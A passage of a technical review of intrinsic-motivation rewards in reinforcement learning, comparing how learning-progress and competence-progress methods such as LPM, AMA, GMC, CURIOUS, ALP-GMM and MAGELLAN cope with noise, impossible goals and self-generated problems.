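A fair coin is harmless here, because the best forecast has the same squared error on every toss, so σ is zero. With static, if a pixel's brightness follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, the squared errors have a standard deviation of about 1.41, and windows of 25 give an average reward of 0.32. Testing an old and a new model on the same observations removes much of this false progress, because the same noise affects both models.

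Signed progress avoids the bias only while the agent considers one source at a time. Suppose the agent chooses among ten sources of noise and the improving skill, again with σ = 1 and windows of 25. The estimate for each noise source averages zero, but the highest of the ten averages about 0.44. There is a 99% chance that at least one exceeds 0.1, so an agent that picks the highest estimate will almost certainly pick noise. With 100 sources of noise, the highest estimate averages about 0.71.

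Such a mistake partly corrects itself, because when the agent visits the source, new prediction errors bring the estimate back toward zero. The agent may then move to another source that looks good by chance. Underestimates last longer. If bad luck makes a learnable skill look as though it is getting worse, the agent stays away and collects no data that could correct the estimate. Occasional random actions, like those of the IAC robot, are one protection against this.

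### Sources that keep changing

An agent can also make real progress indefinitely on something of no lasting value. Suppose that every 100 tosses, someone replaces the coin of unknown bias with another whose bias is equally unpredictable. An agent that starts afresh with each coin gains about 2.7 bits per coin. After a million tosses it has gained about 27,000 bits, compared with 9.4 if the coin had never changed. Each estimate is accurate but becomes useless when the next coin arrives.

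An ideal agent could eventually stop earning reward even from these coins, because its hypotheses can include a rule that the bias changes every 100 tosses. Once it is sure of that rule, each new bias is another random outcome and doesn't change its beliefs about how the world works. A practical world model that learns only the current bias can't represent the rule. Whether the coins count as noise or as something to learn therefore depends on what the model can represent.

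Adjusting the window or the averaging will not solve this, because agents often need to respond to change. In the third test by Lopes and colleagues, responding to change let the agents find a new route to the goal. Responding the same way to a wall display that changes every hour would waste their time, but the improvement could be just as large. The problem also arises if the agent causes the changes itself.

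Endless novelty has a similar effect even when the rules stay the same. Sun and colleagues imagine an unlimited row of slot machines in which machine n has n possible outcomes. The expected information from a first pull grows like log n, so an agent that gains access to larger machines quickly enough can expect ever larger rewards, and their total may be infinite even if the agent discounts future rewards. They conclude that the agent's goal makes sense only if there is a limit on the information in the environment or on how fast it grows. The infinite telephone directory contains unlimited information, so it fails the first condition.

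### When nothing else pays

Even a perfect measure of learning progress only reduces the reward for watching noise to zero, which is enough to make the agent leave if it expects to learn something elsewhere. But if it has mastered everything within reach, or cannot yet make progress on what remains, every option earns zero reward, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer any of them.

KL-KSA left the dispenser in the grid tests because it chose at random between equally good actions, one of which was to stand still. If it had always broken ties by standing still, it would have stayed beside the dispenser indefinitely, with the same reward and the same beliefs. A short planning horizon can also produce such ties while there is still something to learn. The agents in these tests looked only six moves ahead, so anything further away could not affect their choice.

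Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain, and otherwise takes the action it thinks will bring the most task reward. As the expected gain falls to zero, it explores less and pursues the task more. Cohen and colleagues prove that its performance then approaches the best possible, provided the agent does not become more and more farsighted over time. An agent with no task reward has no comparable goal to pursue when it expects to learn nothing more.

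## What happens when progress-driven agents are tested against noise?

Only experiments can show whether a neural network's estimate of its own progress is good enough to withstand noise. Researchers usually add a source of noise to an environment and measure how much less the agent explores or learns.

An agent can do well on a noise test in two ways. It can turn away from the noise toward something it can learn, or it can treat the noise like everything else and spend no more time on it than a random agent would. Researchers describe both as robustness to noise, but only the first is better than acting at random.

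### Early comparisons

Linke and colleagues compared 14 intrinsic rewards for agents that make many predictions at once, and they knew of no earlier comparison of this kind that was as broad. They tried more than 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings, running each 200 times. After the test with one drifting number, they ran two harder tests.

In one of these experiments, the sources changed places without warning after 50,000 steps, and two of them then drifted. No choice of windows made the window-based reward work well here. The agent sampled the sources sensibly only when the experimenters slowed its learning. With a step size of about 0.008, it favoured the drifting numbers, but its average error was 0.650, compared with 0.300 at a step size of 0.25, where it sampled everything about equally. The slower agent made sensible choices because it predicted poorly. Its predictions lagged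 behind the drifting numbers, and the reward responded to that lag.

The other test had eight sources: two constant, three noisy and three that kept changing, one of them in rare, large jumps. The reward for weight change gave the lowest error and clearly beat random choice. With two other rewards, an approximate Bayesian surprise and the variance of the agent's predictions, the agent chose the jumping source almost every time and did worse than an agent choosing at random.

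An agent succeeds in these tests by spending most of its time on numbers that wander indefinitely. This is correct behaviour here because Linke and colleagues judged the agent on how closely it tracked every number. The same behaviour could count as fixation in an environment where the agent had something more useful to do.

Kim and colleagues gave their agent a choice between watching noise and watching lifelike behaviour. The agent stood in the middle of a virtual room and turned to watch coloured spheres in the four corners. In the mixed room, one sphere stayed still, one moved back and forth, one moved at random, and the fourth corner showed a lifelike behaviour such as a chase or a game of peekaboo. In the noisy room, the spheres in three of the four corners moved at random. The researchers repeated the experiment with eight versions of the lifelike behaviour.

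The study compared γ-Progress, which tests the world model against a running average of its past versions, with four other rewards. One was ensemble disagreement, which rewards the agent when several world models trained on the same data make different predictions. In the table, a score of 2 means the agent's final error was half that of an agent turning at random. Fixation means the agent in the noisy room gave the lifelike spheres much less attention, relative to the others, than the random agent did.

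| Reward | Score, mixed room | Score, noisy room | Fixation on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress over one update | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

The γ-Progress agent often watched the lifelike spheres intently at first, then lost its preference for them as its predictions became accurate. Measuring progress over one update never caused fixation on noise, but it also rarely produced a preference for anything else.

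γ-Progress leads by a large but imprecise margin, with standard errors of 3.57 and 5.29 on its two scores. The error bars on the learning curves come from the best five of ten runs, which leaves out the worst failures. The agent also received the exact positions of the spheres in view instead of having to find them in an image, and its world model had built-in information about which spheres affected each other. An earlier version without that built-in information did not work.

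### Estimating the noise directly

Instead of measuring progress, an agent can try to estimate how much of its uncertainty is reducible. Ensemble disagreement does this with several world models f₁, f₂, … that start from different random weights:

i = Varⱼ[ fⱼ(s, a) ]

The models' predictions differ in an unfamiliar situation because they have had no common data to learn from. With a coin, they should all learn to predict one half, so the reward for disagreement should disappear even though the tosses stay random.

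This works only if the models converge. Kim and colleagues found that their models did not converge on one prediction for the randomly moving spheres. They used three models because their computers lacked the memory for more. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that the method fails when a source of noise can produce very many new observations.

Their own method, the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), predicts both the next observation and the variance of that prediction, then subtracts the variance from the error:

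i = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − η · Σ σ̂²

μ̂ is the predicted observation, σ̂² is the predicted variance of each of its elements, and η sets how much of that variance to subtract. For the fair coin, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so the reward is zero when η is 1.

The agent learns the variance by minimizing, for each element,

error² / σ̂² + λ · log σ̂²

A higher predicted variance makes the first term smaller but the second larger. The best compromise is the average squared error divided by λ. The agent therefore learns the true variance when λ = 1, ten times the true variance when λ = 0.1, and a tenth of it when λ = 10.

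The choice of λ can determine whether agents keep exploring despite noise. In the grid world where static had trapped RND, agents with λ = 0.1 discovered 92 new states with noise and 100 without it. With λ = 1, they discovered 5 with noise and 85 without. Mavor-Parker and colleagues explain that the sparse observations in this world made the network predict too little uncertainty, which the lower λ helped correct. They also set negative rewards to zero, in case the network overestimated the noise.

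In Super Mario Bros., the agent got furthest without noise when λ = 10, reaching a distance of 1,092, but with noise the same setting got it only to 451. With λ = 1 and less subtraction (η = 1), it reached 725 without noise and 814 with noise. A setting that works well without noise may therefore work badly with it, and a designer may not know in advance which kind of environment the agent will face.

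With suitable settings, AMA handled noise better than the other methods. Ensembles also handled it in the grid world, but they, ICM and RND all failed in Mario and Space Invaders when the experimenters added an action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Ensembles did even worse in Mario when random pixels replaced the photographs. These agents had no task reward to draw them away from the noise. Without added noise, however, ICM and RND explored both games better than AMA.

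Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an unintended trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. In the game, a car robs banks in a set of mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze for another. An ICM agent repeatedly drove in and out, dropping dynamite that exploded at moments it could not predict. Most of the other agents did not fall into this trap. Subtracting the predicted variance from ICM's error also prevented this behavior.

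The original AMA, which predicts pixels, learned that the police do not chase a car that robs no banks, which let it explore for very long periods. The agent explored the maze well in four of the five runs but stopped exploring in the fifth. Removing the reward for noise does not guarantee that the remaining reward will keep an agent moving.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not remove exactly the random part of the error. Variance estimates are also least reliable for unfamiliar observations, the ones an exploring agent is supposed to seek.

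### How Learning Progress Monitoring works

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which Hou and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, avoids estimating the noise. It uses two networks:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Its error, ε, is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual observations.
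2. The agent stores each observation and action, with the resulting error, in a short queue. The queue held 100 entries in the maze experiments and 128 in the Atari games.
3. An error model g learns from the queue how large an error to expect for a given observation and action. Since the errors in the queue date from before the latest update, g estimates how well an earlier dynamics model would have done.
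4. After the update, the agent acts again and receives the expected old error minus the actual new one:

i = g(o, a) − ε_new

The reward is zero until the queue is full, and on static it averages zero.

The error model closely resembles the confidence module that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. But his reward compared two expected errors, while LPM compares an expected error with an actual one, so chance still affects each LPM reward. In a frame of 160 × 120 colour pixels, independent static mostly averages out, and the logarithm of the error varies by only about 0.006 between frames. The error varies more for random photographs, because some are much closer than others to the average image that a model learns to predict.

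The queue can also hold errors from more than one update. In the noisy MNIST test described below, the dynamics model changed at every step while the queue held 100 errors, so the error model learned from several earlier versions of the dynamics model at once. This makes LPM more like γ-Progress than it appears from its formula.

The logarithm also removes the cap on how much total reward a learnable source can give. Source B's error falls by 20% with every block of visits, so a reward based on plain differences fades almost to zero, while one based on logarithms stays at log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 per block for as long as the error keeps shrinking at that rate. Reducing an error from a millionth to half a millionth earns as much as reducing it from 1 to a half. In practice, noise or the limits of the network will usually stop the decline.

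### What the theorem guarantees

Hou and colleagues prove a relationship between LPM's reward and information gain (IG):

i ≥ IG / c

When the noise follows a bell curve, c is half the number of observations, n/2. The paper concludes that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality gives only a minimum for the reward. A small reward means that the information gain is also small, at most c · i, but a large reward does not guarantee a large gain.

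Suppose an agent considers two models equally likely, and after 20 observations one model's mean squared error is 7.4 times smaller than the other's. The theorem's reward is then 1, and the information gain is 1 bit, because the agent has ruled out one of two possibilities. If it instead starts with 16 equally likely models, and one has an error 2.7 times smaller than each of the others, the reward is slightly lower, at 0.94, but the information gain is almost 4 bits. In the two-model case, the reward grows without limit as the worse model's error grows, while the information gain can never exceed 1 bit.

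The bound also becomes weaker with experience. A reward of 0.01 after 100 observations means the agent has gained at most 0.5 nats, while the same reward after 10,000 observations allows a gain of up to 50 nats.

The proof assumes that the noise is independent from one observation to the next and has the same spread everywhere. A noisy television breaks this assumption because observations vary more there than elsewhere. Hou and colleagues say the theorem is difficult to analyse without their assumption about noise, and turn to experiments instead. The proof also concerns an average over all the models an agent considers possible, whereas the error model in LPM learns from the past errors of a single network.

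Hou and colleagues intend a second theorem to show that the error model is necessary. They argue that if an agent instead kept one old model for comparison, its reward could be negative even when it had gained information. This can happen only if the old model fits the data better than the new one, and it cannot happen if the agent follows their recommendation to use the best-fitting model as the new one. The error model may still have practical advantages, but their experiments do not compare LPM with a version that stores the old model.

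### LPM with and without noise

Noisy MNIST tests the reward without an agent that makes choices. The learner sees pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 is always followed by an identical image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A good reward should eventually be the same for both kinds of pair. LPM's reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. AMA's reward took about 400 steps to do so and differed between the two kinds along the way.

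The third method in this test was EDT, which rewards observations that seem many steps away from anything else in the current episode. It kept giving higher rewards for the random digits.

Hou and colleagues then put agents without any task reward in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, and ran each method ten times. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels, and in another, the agent saw a random photograph when it did nothing. LPM visited the most places in both, with 1,434 and 1,340 respectively. In the maze without noise, EDT led with 1,276. LPM visited about 1,269 there, calculated from its average of 1,347.6 over the three versions.

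LPM visited an average of 95 more places than the next best method. But it also visited about 165 more places with the noisy wall than without it. A noisy wall is unlikely to help an agent explore, so differences of this size may have other causes, including chance.

LPM's weakest result without noise came in MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The experimenters removed the usual rewards and placed three new ones at random. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that could freeze the car and replace its observation with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of cells visited over five runs. EME is another method that rewards an agent for reaching observations unlike earlier ones.

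| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| ICM | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |
| EME | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 |
| EDT | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| AMA | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |

Hou and colleagues emphasize that LPM lost the least to noise, 12.4% of its coverage, while the ensemble lost 33.1%. But LPM started with less coverage, ranking fifth of seven without noise. Under noise, its range of about 52% to 82% includes the ensemble's entire range and overlaps with EDT's. Five runs are too few to show that LPM is better than the ensemble there. A designer who chose LPM would give up about 15 percentage points without noise for an uncertain gain of 6 with it.

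AMA's result is hard to interpret. AMA covered only a third of the cells even without noise, so noise alone cannot explain its low coverage. Its performance is also known to depend heavily on its settings. Any comparison in which a method's inventors also run the rival methods calls for similar caution.

The Atari tests used far more runs, 128 for each method. Hou and colleagues tried three games, each with and without an idle action that brought up a random photograph. LPM had the highest average score in four of the six cases. With the photographs, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in the normal version of Space Invaders, but its score fell to zero with the photographs.

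In Montezuma's Revenge, with no added noise, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million. The LPM agent's intrinsic reward declined as the agent finished exploring the rooms it could reach, then jumped when it entered a new area. A progress signal should behave this way in a large world, because a new area gives the agent more to learn.

In a grid world where curiosity can lead an agent into deadly lava, LPM and ICM reached the goal about equally often and did much better than the other methods. LPM's advantage therefore seems to lie mainly in noisy environments. When there is little noise, simpler rewards can match or beat it.

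### Following the direction of learning

In May 2026, Blad and colleagues proposed gradient-momentum coupling (GMC), which measures progress in the weights of the world model. After each observation, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which shows how the error depends on each weight and therefore which way to adjust it. GMC also keeps a running average of past gradients, known as momentum. A weight's momentum builds up when successive observations push it in the same direction, but stays small when noise pushes it up and down, because the pushes cancel.

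The reward for an observation combines the two:

i = (1/√d) · Σₖ | gₖ · mₖ / sₖ |

The sum runs over all d weights. For weight k, gₖ is the gradient from the new observation, mₖ is the momentum, and sₖ is a scale that stops a few weights with large gradients from dominating. The reward is high when an observation affects weights that are already changing steadily. Because of the absolute value, a change against the current trend counts as much as a change along it.

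To test GMC against noise, Blad and colleagues trained an image classifier and let an agent choose which of four groups each training image came from. Each time an image appeared, they drew its label at random from the classes in its group. One group had a single class, so its labels were always correct. The others had two, three and four classes, which made 50%, 67% and 75% of the label information irreducible noise. They ran each method 20 times on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 20 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

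The next table shows the total error over the course of training, relative to an agent that chose groups at random. Lower is better.

| Reward | Photographs | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prediction error | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Size of the gradient, without momentum | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Recent change in average error | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| GMC | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error went to the noisiest group. With GMC, the agent neither sought nor avoided noise. It divided its choices almost evenly among the four groups, so it learned about as well as an agent with no intrinsic reward.

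GMC even chose the noise-free group slightly less often than the others once the classifier had mastered it. Blad and colleagues explain that momentum is close to zero for every group by then, while individual gradients are close to zero only for the group without noise. The noisy groups therefore still give a small reward when there is nothing left to learn.

The training objective also pushed every agent toward choosing evenly. It included a bonus for varied choices, which dominates when the intrinsic reward becomes weak, so a faded reward signal would also produce an even split. That may be enough to prevent fixation in an agent with other things to do, but an agent surrounded mostly by noise would still spend most of its time on noise.

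The agent using GMC showed clearer preferences when Blad and colleagues scrambled the labels once and kept them fixed, so that the classifier could memorize them. It tended to choose the groups in which its error was falling fastest. In one version, it practised a group briefly while progress was quick, left it, then returned about a third of the way through the run, as progress on the other groups ran out, and stayed with it. The agent using prediction error instead favoured whichever group had the highest error.

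This sensible order did not speed up learning. On photographs, GMC's total error was 1% higher than with random choice. On digits it was 4% lower, but choosing by prediction error lowered it by 8%. The labels were also arbitrary, so the agent was only memorizing them. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that GMC cannot distinguish useful learning from memorization.

Their strongest result came from a test without added noise. An agent had to cross two, three, four or six connected rooms, opening the doors between them, to reach a single reward. It could see only a small area in front of it. When it turned, it saw things that its world model could not predict from the previous view, so the outcome of every turn was effectively partly random.

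Blad and colleagues ran three agents 50 times in each environment: one with no intrinsic reward, one with ICM, and one with ICM's networks but GMC as the reward. With three or four rooms, ICM helped, and GMC helped more. With six rooms, ICM was hardly better than no intrinsic reward, while the GMC agent still solved the task. In the six-room environment, the ICM agent spent the great majority of its steps turning around, and it got a larger share of its intrinsic reward from turning than the GMC agent did.

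The last two agents differed only in their reward formula, so the comparison is good evidence that prediction error caused the trouble. It does not show that GMC is the best replacement. Blad and colleagues expected that LPM might also help in these rooms but did not test it, because its second network would have changed more than the reward.

### Where the tests stop

Most of these experiments use artificial noise, such as random pixels, labels or photographs, that is unrelated to what the agent is trying to learn. In the maze and the Atari games, the agent could avoid the photographs by not choosing an idle action, and it lost little by doing so. Noise outside the laboratory may be harder to separate from useful information. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that watches another robot whose goal it does not understand. The second robot's movements are not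 random, but they might look random to the first for a long time, and the first may need to predict some of them to do its job. Bank Heist and the connected rooms come closer to this problem because their unpredictability is part of the environment.

The experiments are also short, given that open-ended agents are meant to keep exploring indefinitely. The Noisy MNIST experiment lasted 600 training steps, and an episode in LPM's maze lasted 50,000. The longest connected-room experiment ran for 20 million steps, but the agent still had a goal to find. Small errors in measuring progress matter most after an agent has learned nearly everything within reach, because even a weak false reward can then exceed all the others. A test that ends while there is still plenty to learn is unlikely to reveal this problem.

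None of these agents could alter its own measure of progress. They could choose what to observe, but the experimenters fixed the windows, the queue, the update schedule and the old model used for comparison. The agents also could not set themselves new problems, or deliberately let their predictions get worse so they could improve them again.

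## Can progress in competence steer agents away from impossible and trivial goals?

An autotelic agent, which sets and practises its own goals, can measure progress by how often it succeeds instead of how well it predicts. This measure, called competence progress, is especially good at identifying impossible goals. A robot that tries to lift a table bolted to the floor always fails, so its success rate stays at zero, without the random variation that can make static look like progress. Its success rate at a goal it has mastered also stays constant, at 100%. Neither goal offers progress, so the robot can spend its time on goals where its success rate is changing.

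### Choosing goals by progress

*Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) extended the IAC robot's method from predictions to goals. In its system, SAGG-RIAC, a slower level picks a goal, such as a position for the robot's hand, and a faster level tries out movements to reach it.

Competence depends on how closely the result of an attempt matches the goal. According to *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstrations* (2011), SAGG-RIAC divides possible goals into regions and scores each region by competence progress on the most recent goals attempted there. In one of its modes, it picks a promising region and sets a new goal close to the one the robot did worst on. Because a near miss counts as more competent than a wide one, the robot can register progress before it first succeeds. It can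 also make some progress on a goal just out of reach, until it can get no closer.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, used plain success or failure instead. Their simulated robot arm faced two cubes on a table and had four kinds of goal: moving its gripper to a point, pushing a cube, lifting a cube to a point, and stacking one cube on the other. The agent spent 10% of its episodes testing itself. For each kind of goal, it calculated

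C = successes in the last l tests / l

LP = C(now) − C(l tests ago)

Choosing among the goals is then a bandit problem, named after slot machines. The agent does not know in advance which option pays best, and the payoffs change as it learns. With N kinds of goal, CURIOUS picks kind k with probability

pₖ = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LPₖ| / Σ|LP|

Here ε is the share of choices that the agent makes at random. The table shows an invented example with ε = 0.2.

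| Kind of goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Improving | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Being forgotten | 90% | 80% | 32% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The random choices are necessary because an impossible goal looks the same as one that is too hard for now. In the run Colas and colleagues describe, lifting and stacking showed little progress for the first 35,000 episodes. An agent that had dropped them completely would never have found out that they had become learnable.

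The researchers then added goals the arm could not achieve, such as pushing cubes that were out of reach and moved at random. With seven kinds of impossible goal and four achievable ones, an agent choosing at random spends 36% of its time on goals it can learn. The progress-driven agent's advantage over random choice grew with the number of impossible goals.

CURIOUS also coped better than random choice with a sensor fault that shifted the apparent position of one cube. Because CURIOUS uses absolute progress, the drop in success drew the agent back to the affected goals. The agent regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for random choice. Colas and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate, like other window-based estimates, reacts late when the agent masters a goal.

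### When many tasks are out of reach

CURIOUS needs a short list of goals, which its designers wrote by hand. Other researchers have used progress to choose tasks from a continuous range, calling the program that picks the tasks the "teacher" and the learning agent the "student". *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) had already shown that such a teacher could do about as well as a hand-made schedule of five increasingly difficult Minecraft mazes. An agent trained only on the hardest maze made no progress.

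Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, trained a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses with stumps of varying height and spacing. Their teacher, ALP-GMM, works as follows:

1. After each course, it finds the most similar course that the student tried earlier. The progress score is the absolute difference between the two total rewards, |r_new − r_old|.
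2. After every 250 courses, it sorts the latest courses and their scores into a few bell-shaped clusters.
3. It picks a cluster in proportion to its average score and draws the next course from it. One course in five is random.

Portelas and colleagues then raised the maximum stump height, which added more courses the walker could not cross. The table shows the percentage of the original test courses that the walker mastered, averaged over 32 runs. RIAC is a later version of IAC, and Covar-GMM resembles ALP-GMM but ignores declines in performance and compares only recent courses.

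| Teacher | Stumps up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 39.6 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Covar-GMM | 33.3 | 27.6 | 24.1 |
| RIAC | 32.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| Random choice | 18.2 | 17.4 | 12.6 |

ALP-GMM did best throughout. Portelas and colleagues consider it robust because its five-point decline was not statistically significant, but its results varied widely between runs, and the decline may well be real.

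The benefit also depended on the student. A four-legged walker mastered nearly every course even when the teacher chose at random. A short-legged walker, for which most courses were impossible, did best with a hand-made curriculum that started on the easiest ones, whereas ALP-GMM had to find the few learnable courses by chance. But with the standard walker, ALP-GMM beat the hand-made curriculum, which ended on courses that were too hard and let the walker forget the easier ones.

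### Learning to collect 107 items

In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI gave a Minecraft agent five minutes to obtain a named item, anything from dirt to a diamond tool. They counted an item as learned if the agent succeeded in more than 5% of attempts.

| Training scheme | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
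| Random choice of item | 17 |
| Random choice, with a bonus for collecting any item on the list | 43 |
| Random choice, with a bonus only for items not yet learned reliably | about 70 |
| Same bonus, items chosen by improvement only | 79 |
| Same bonus, items chosen by absolute progress | 82 |

Most of the gain came from the bonuses, which rewarded the agent for collecting items other than its target. They added about 53 items, and choosing goals by absolute progress added about 12 more. Each figure comes from a single run, because each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but the researchers say results varied little between runs.

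The target list also included six items that later turned out to be impossible to obtain. Choosing targets at random would direct about 5% of attempts at them. The progress curriculum directed 90% of attempts at the items with the most progress, roughly a fifth of the list. If the remaining attempts were split equally among the other items, the impossible ones received less than 1% of all attempts.

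Kanitscheider and colleagues also explain why they measured the change in success rather than success itself. Many earlier curricula chose tasks whose success rate fell between two thresholds, assuming these were neither too easy nor too hard. But the agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle, so if that happens 20% of the time, its success rate can never exceed 20%, even when it has nothing left to learn. A curriculum based on thresholds might keep choosing this task indefinitely, whereas one based on progress would move on to other tasks.

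Goals that depend on luck can still create false progress, as noise does for predictions. When success rates are compared between two windows of 25 attempts, the average absolute difference is about 0.09 for a steady success rate of 20% and about 0.11 for a steady rate of 50%.

### Predicting progress across thousands of goals

An agent with thousands of goals cannot test itself on each one often enough to measure its progress. MAGELLAN (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead learns to predict the agent's success and calculates progress from the predictions.

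The agent is a small language model, Flan-T5, which learns by trial and error in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. Each goal combines an instruction, such as growing a lion, with a list of the objects in the scene. The agent needs water to grow plants and plants to grow animals, so a missing object can make a goal impossible. The main experiment used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible. Another 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore, and 0.1%, or 25 goals, growing a carnivore.

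MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to estimate the agent's chance of success:

1. The second copy reads the goal, and a small added network turns its internal representation of the text into a probability of success, C(g).
2. Training adjusts both parts to match the outcomes of the agent's recent attempts. Since goals with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, a success at one goal also raises the estimates for related ones.
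3. MAGELLAN keeps earlier versions of the estimator. Its progress on a goal is |C_now(g) − C_old(g)|, which it can calculate even for a goal the agent has never tried.
4. The agent picks goals in proportion to this progress. It also picks some at random, starting with all of them and ending with 20%.

A change in the estimated chance of success doesn't always reflect a change in skill. If the estimate for an impossible goal starts at 50% and falls to zero after repeated failures, MAGELLAN records absolute progress of 0.5. This false progress ends when the estimate settles, and the many random choices early in training limit its effect.

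Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with four other ways of measuring progress. The most thorough method tests the agent on every goal at regular intervals. A single round of tests on 25,000 goals would take half as many episodes as the 50,000-episode training run in their first experiment, so they calculated how many episodes this method would need without running it. Online-ALP runs no separate tests. It uses only the outcomes of goals the agent practises and treats each goal separately. The remaining two methods rely on an expert to sort the goals into groups, with one group for each kind of achievable goal and one for all the impossible goals. One tests the agent on samples from each group, while the other, EK-Online-ALP, uses only the outcomes of practice.

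MAGELLAN estimated the agent's success about as accurately as the methods with expert groups, and needed no extra tests. Gaven and colleagues then trained agents for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method. Among the methods without expert groups, only MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success on all four kinds of achievable goal; random choice and Online-ALP did not.

EK-Online-ALP learned faster than MAGELLAN, and Gaven and colleagues attribute this to how it makes random choices. When MAGELLAN picks at random from all 25,000 goals, four picks in five are impossible and one in a thousand involves a carnivore. EK-Online-ALP first picks one of five groups, so one random pick in five is impossible and another one in five involves a carnivore. Even at the end of training, when 20% of its choices are random, MAGELLAN would spend about 16% of its episodes on impossible goals and would randomly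 pick a carnivore goal only about once every 5,000 episodes. Competence progress keeps an agent working on a learnable goal once it has found one, but helps much less with finding one.

MAGELLAN also made useful predictions about new goals. Its estimates differed from the agent's actual success by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for EK-Online-ALP. Online-ALP predicted failure on every new goal, and its average error was 0.53. MAGELLAN's error was largest for carnivore goals, at 0.30. Its internal representation grouped a few of these difficult goals with impossible ones, and an agent that makes this mistake will rarely practise them.

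In a final test, the researchers replaced all the goals during training. If the agent was making progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN applied its estimates to the new carnivore goals and did about as well as EK-Online-ALP. If the agent was making no progress on anything, every method had to search at random, and methods that used the expert groups again had an advantage. Gaven and colleagues caution against generalizing from a small model in a controlled environment to open-ended learning in the real world.

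### Rewards for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard

Larger language models can practise through a form of self-play in which one model writes problems and another, or the same model in a second role, solves them. The writer needs a reward for producing useful problems. *LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) proves that, under most existing training methods, a model learns nothing from questions it always fails or always solves. These methods typically compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the better ones, so they need answers that differ in quality.

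Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model in both roles. It writes short programs and sets problems about them, such as predicting a program's output. Python runs the programs to determine the right answers. If the solver's success rate over several attempts is p, the writer receives

1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and otherwise 0

This formula measures only the solver's current success, although Zhao and colleagues call it a learnability reward and describe their aim as maximizing learning progress. It gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the solver can sometimes solve. With eight attempts at a problem, the reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times.

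Despite this, the method raised a coding model's average score on mathematics and coding tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. The experiment does not show whether a reward for measured progress would have done better.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the need for a program that checks the answers. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. Selvendran and Zhang (2026) explain in *Beyond Uncertainty* that the question writer's reward is min(p, 1 − p), where p is the share of answers that match the most common one, so the reward is highest when half of the answers match.

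The difference between success and progress matters most when a problem's answer key is random or wrong. The table compares a reward for intermediate success with a reward for progress, where success means matching the answer key.

| Problem | Measured success | Reward for intermediate success | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver always fails | Stays at 0% | None | None |
| Solver always succeeds | Stays at 100% | None | None |
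| A coin toss decides each answer | Stays near 50% | Continues indefinitely | Zero on average |
| A random fifth of the answers are wrong | Levels off at 80% | Continues indefinitely | Ends when success levels off |
| The answers all contain the same learnable mistake | Rises from 0% to 100% | Paid while success rises | Paid while success rises |

Progress therefore handles random answers better, but it gives no protection against consistent mistakes. The solver really is improving at giving the wrong answer.

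Absolute Zero guards against randomness by running every program twice and rejecting it if the outputs differ. A program that returned the result of a coin toss would still pass half the time, unless another filter caught it. A deterministic program would pass this check every time, even if it scrambled its input so thoroughly that the solver could only guess whether the output was 0 or 1. The writer's reward would then stay near 0.5 unless the solver learned to follow the scrambling.

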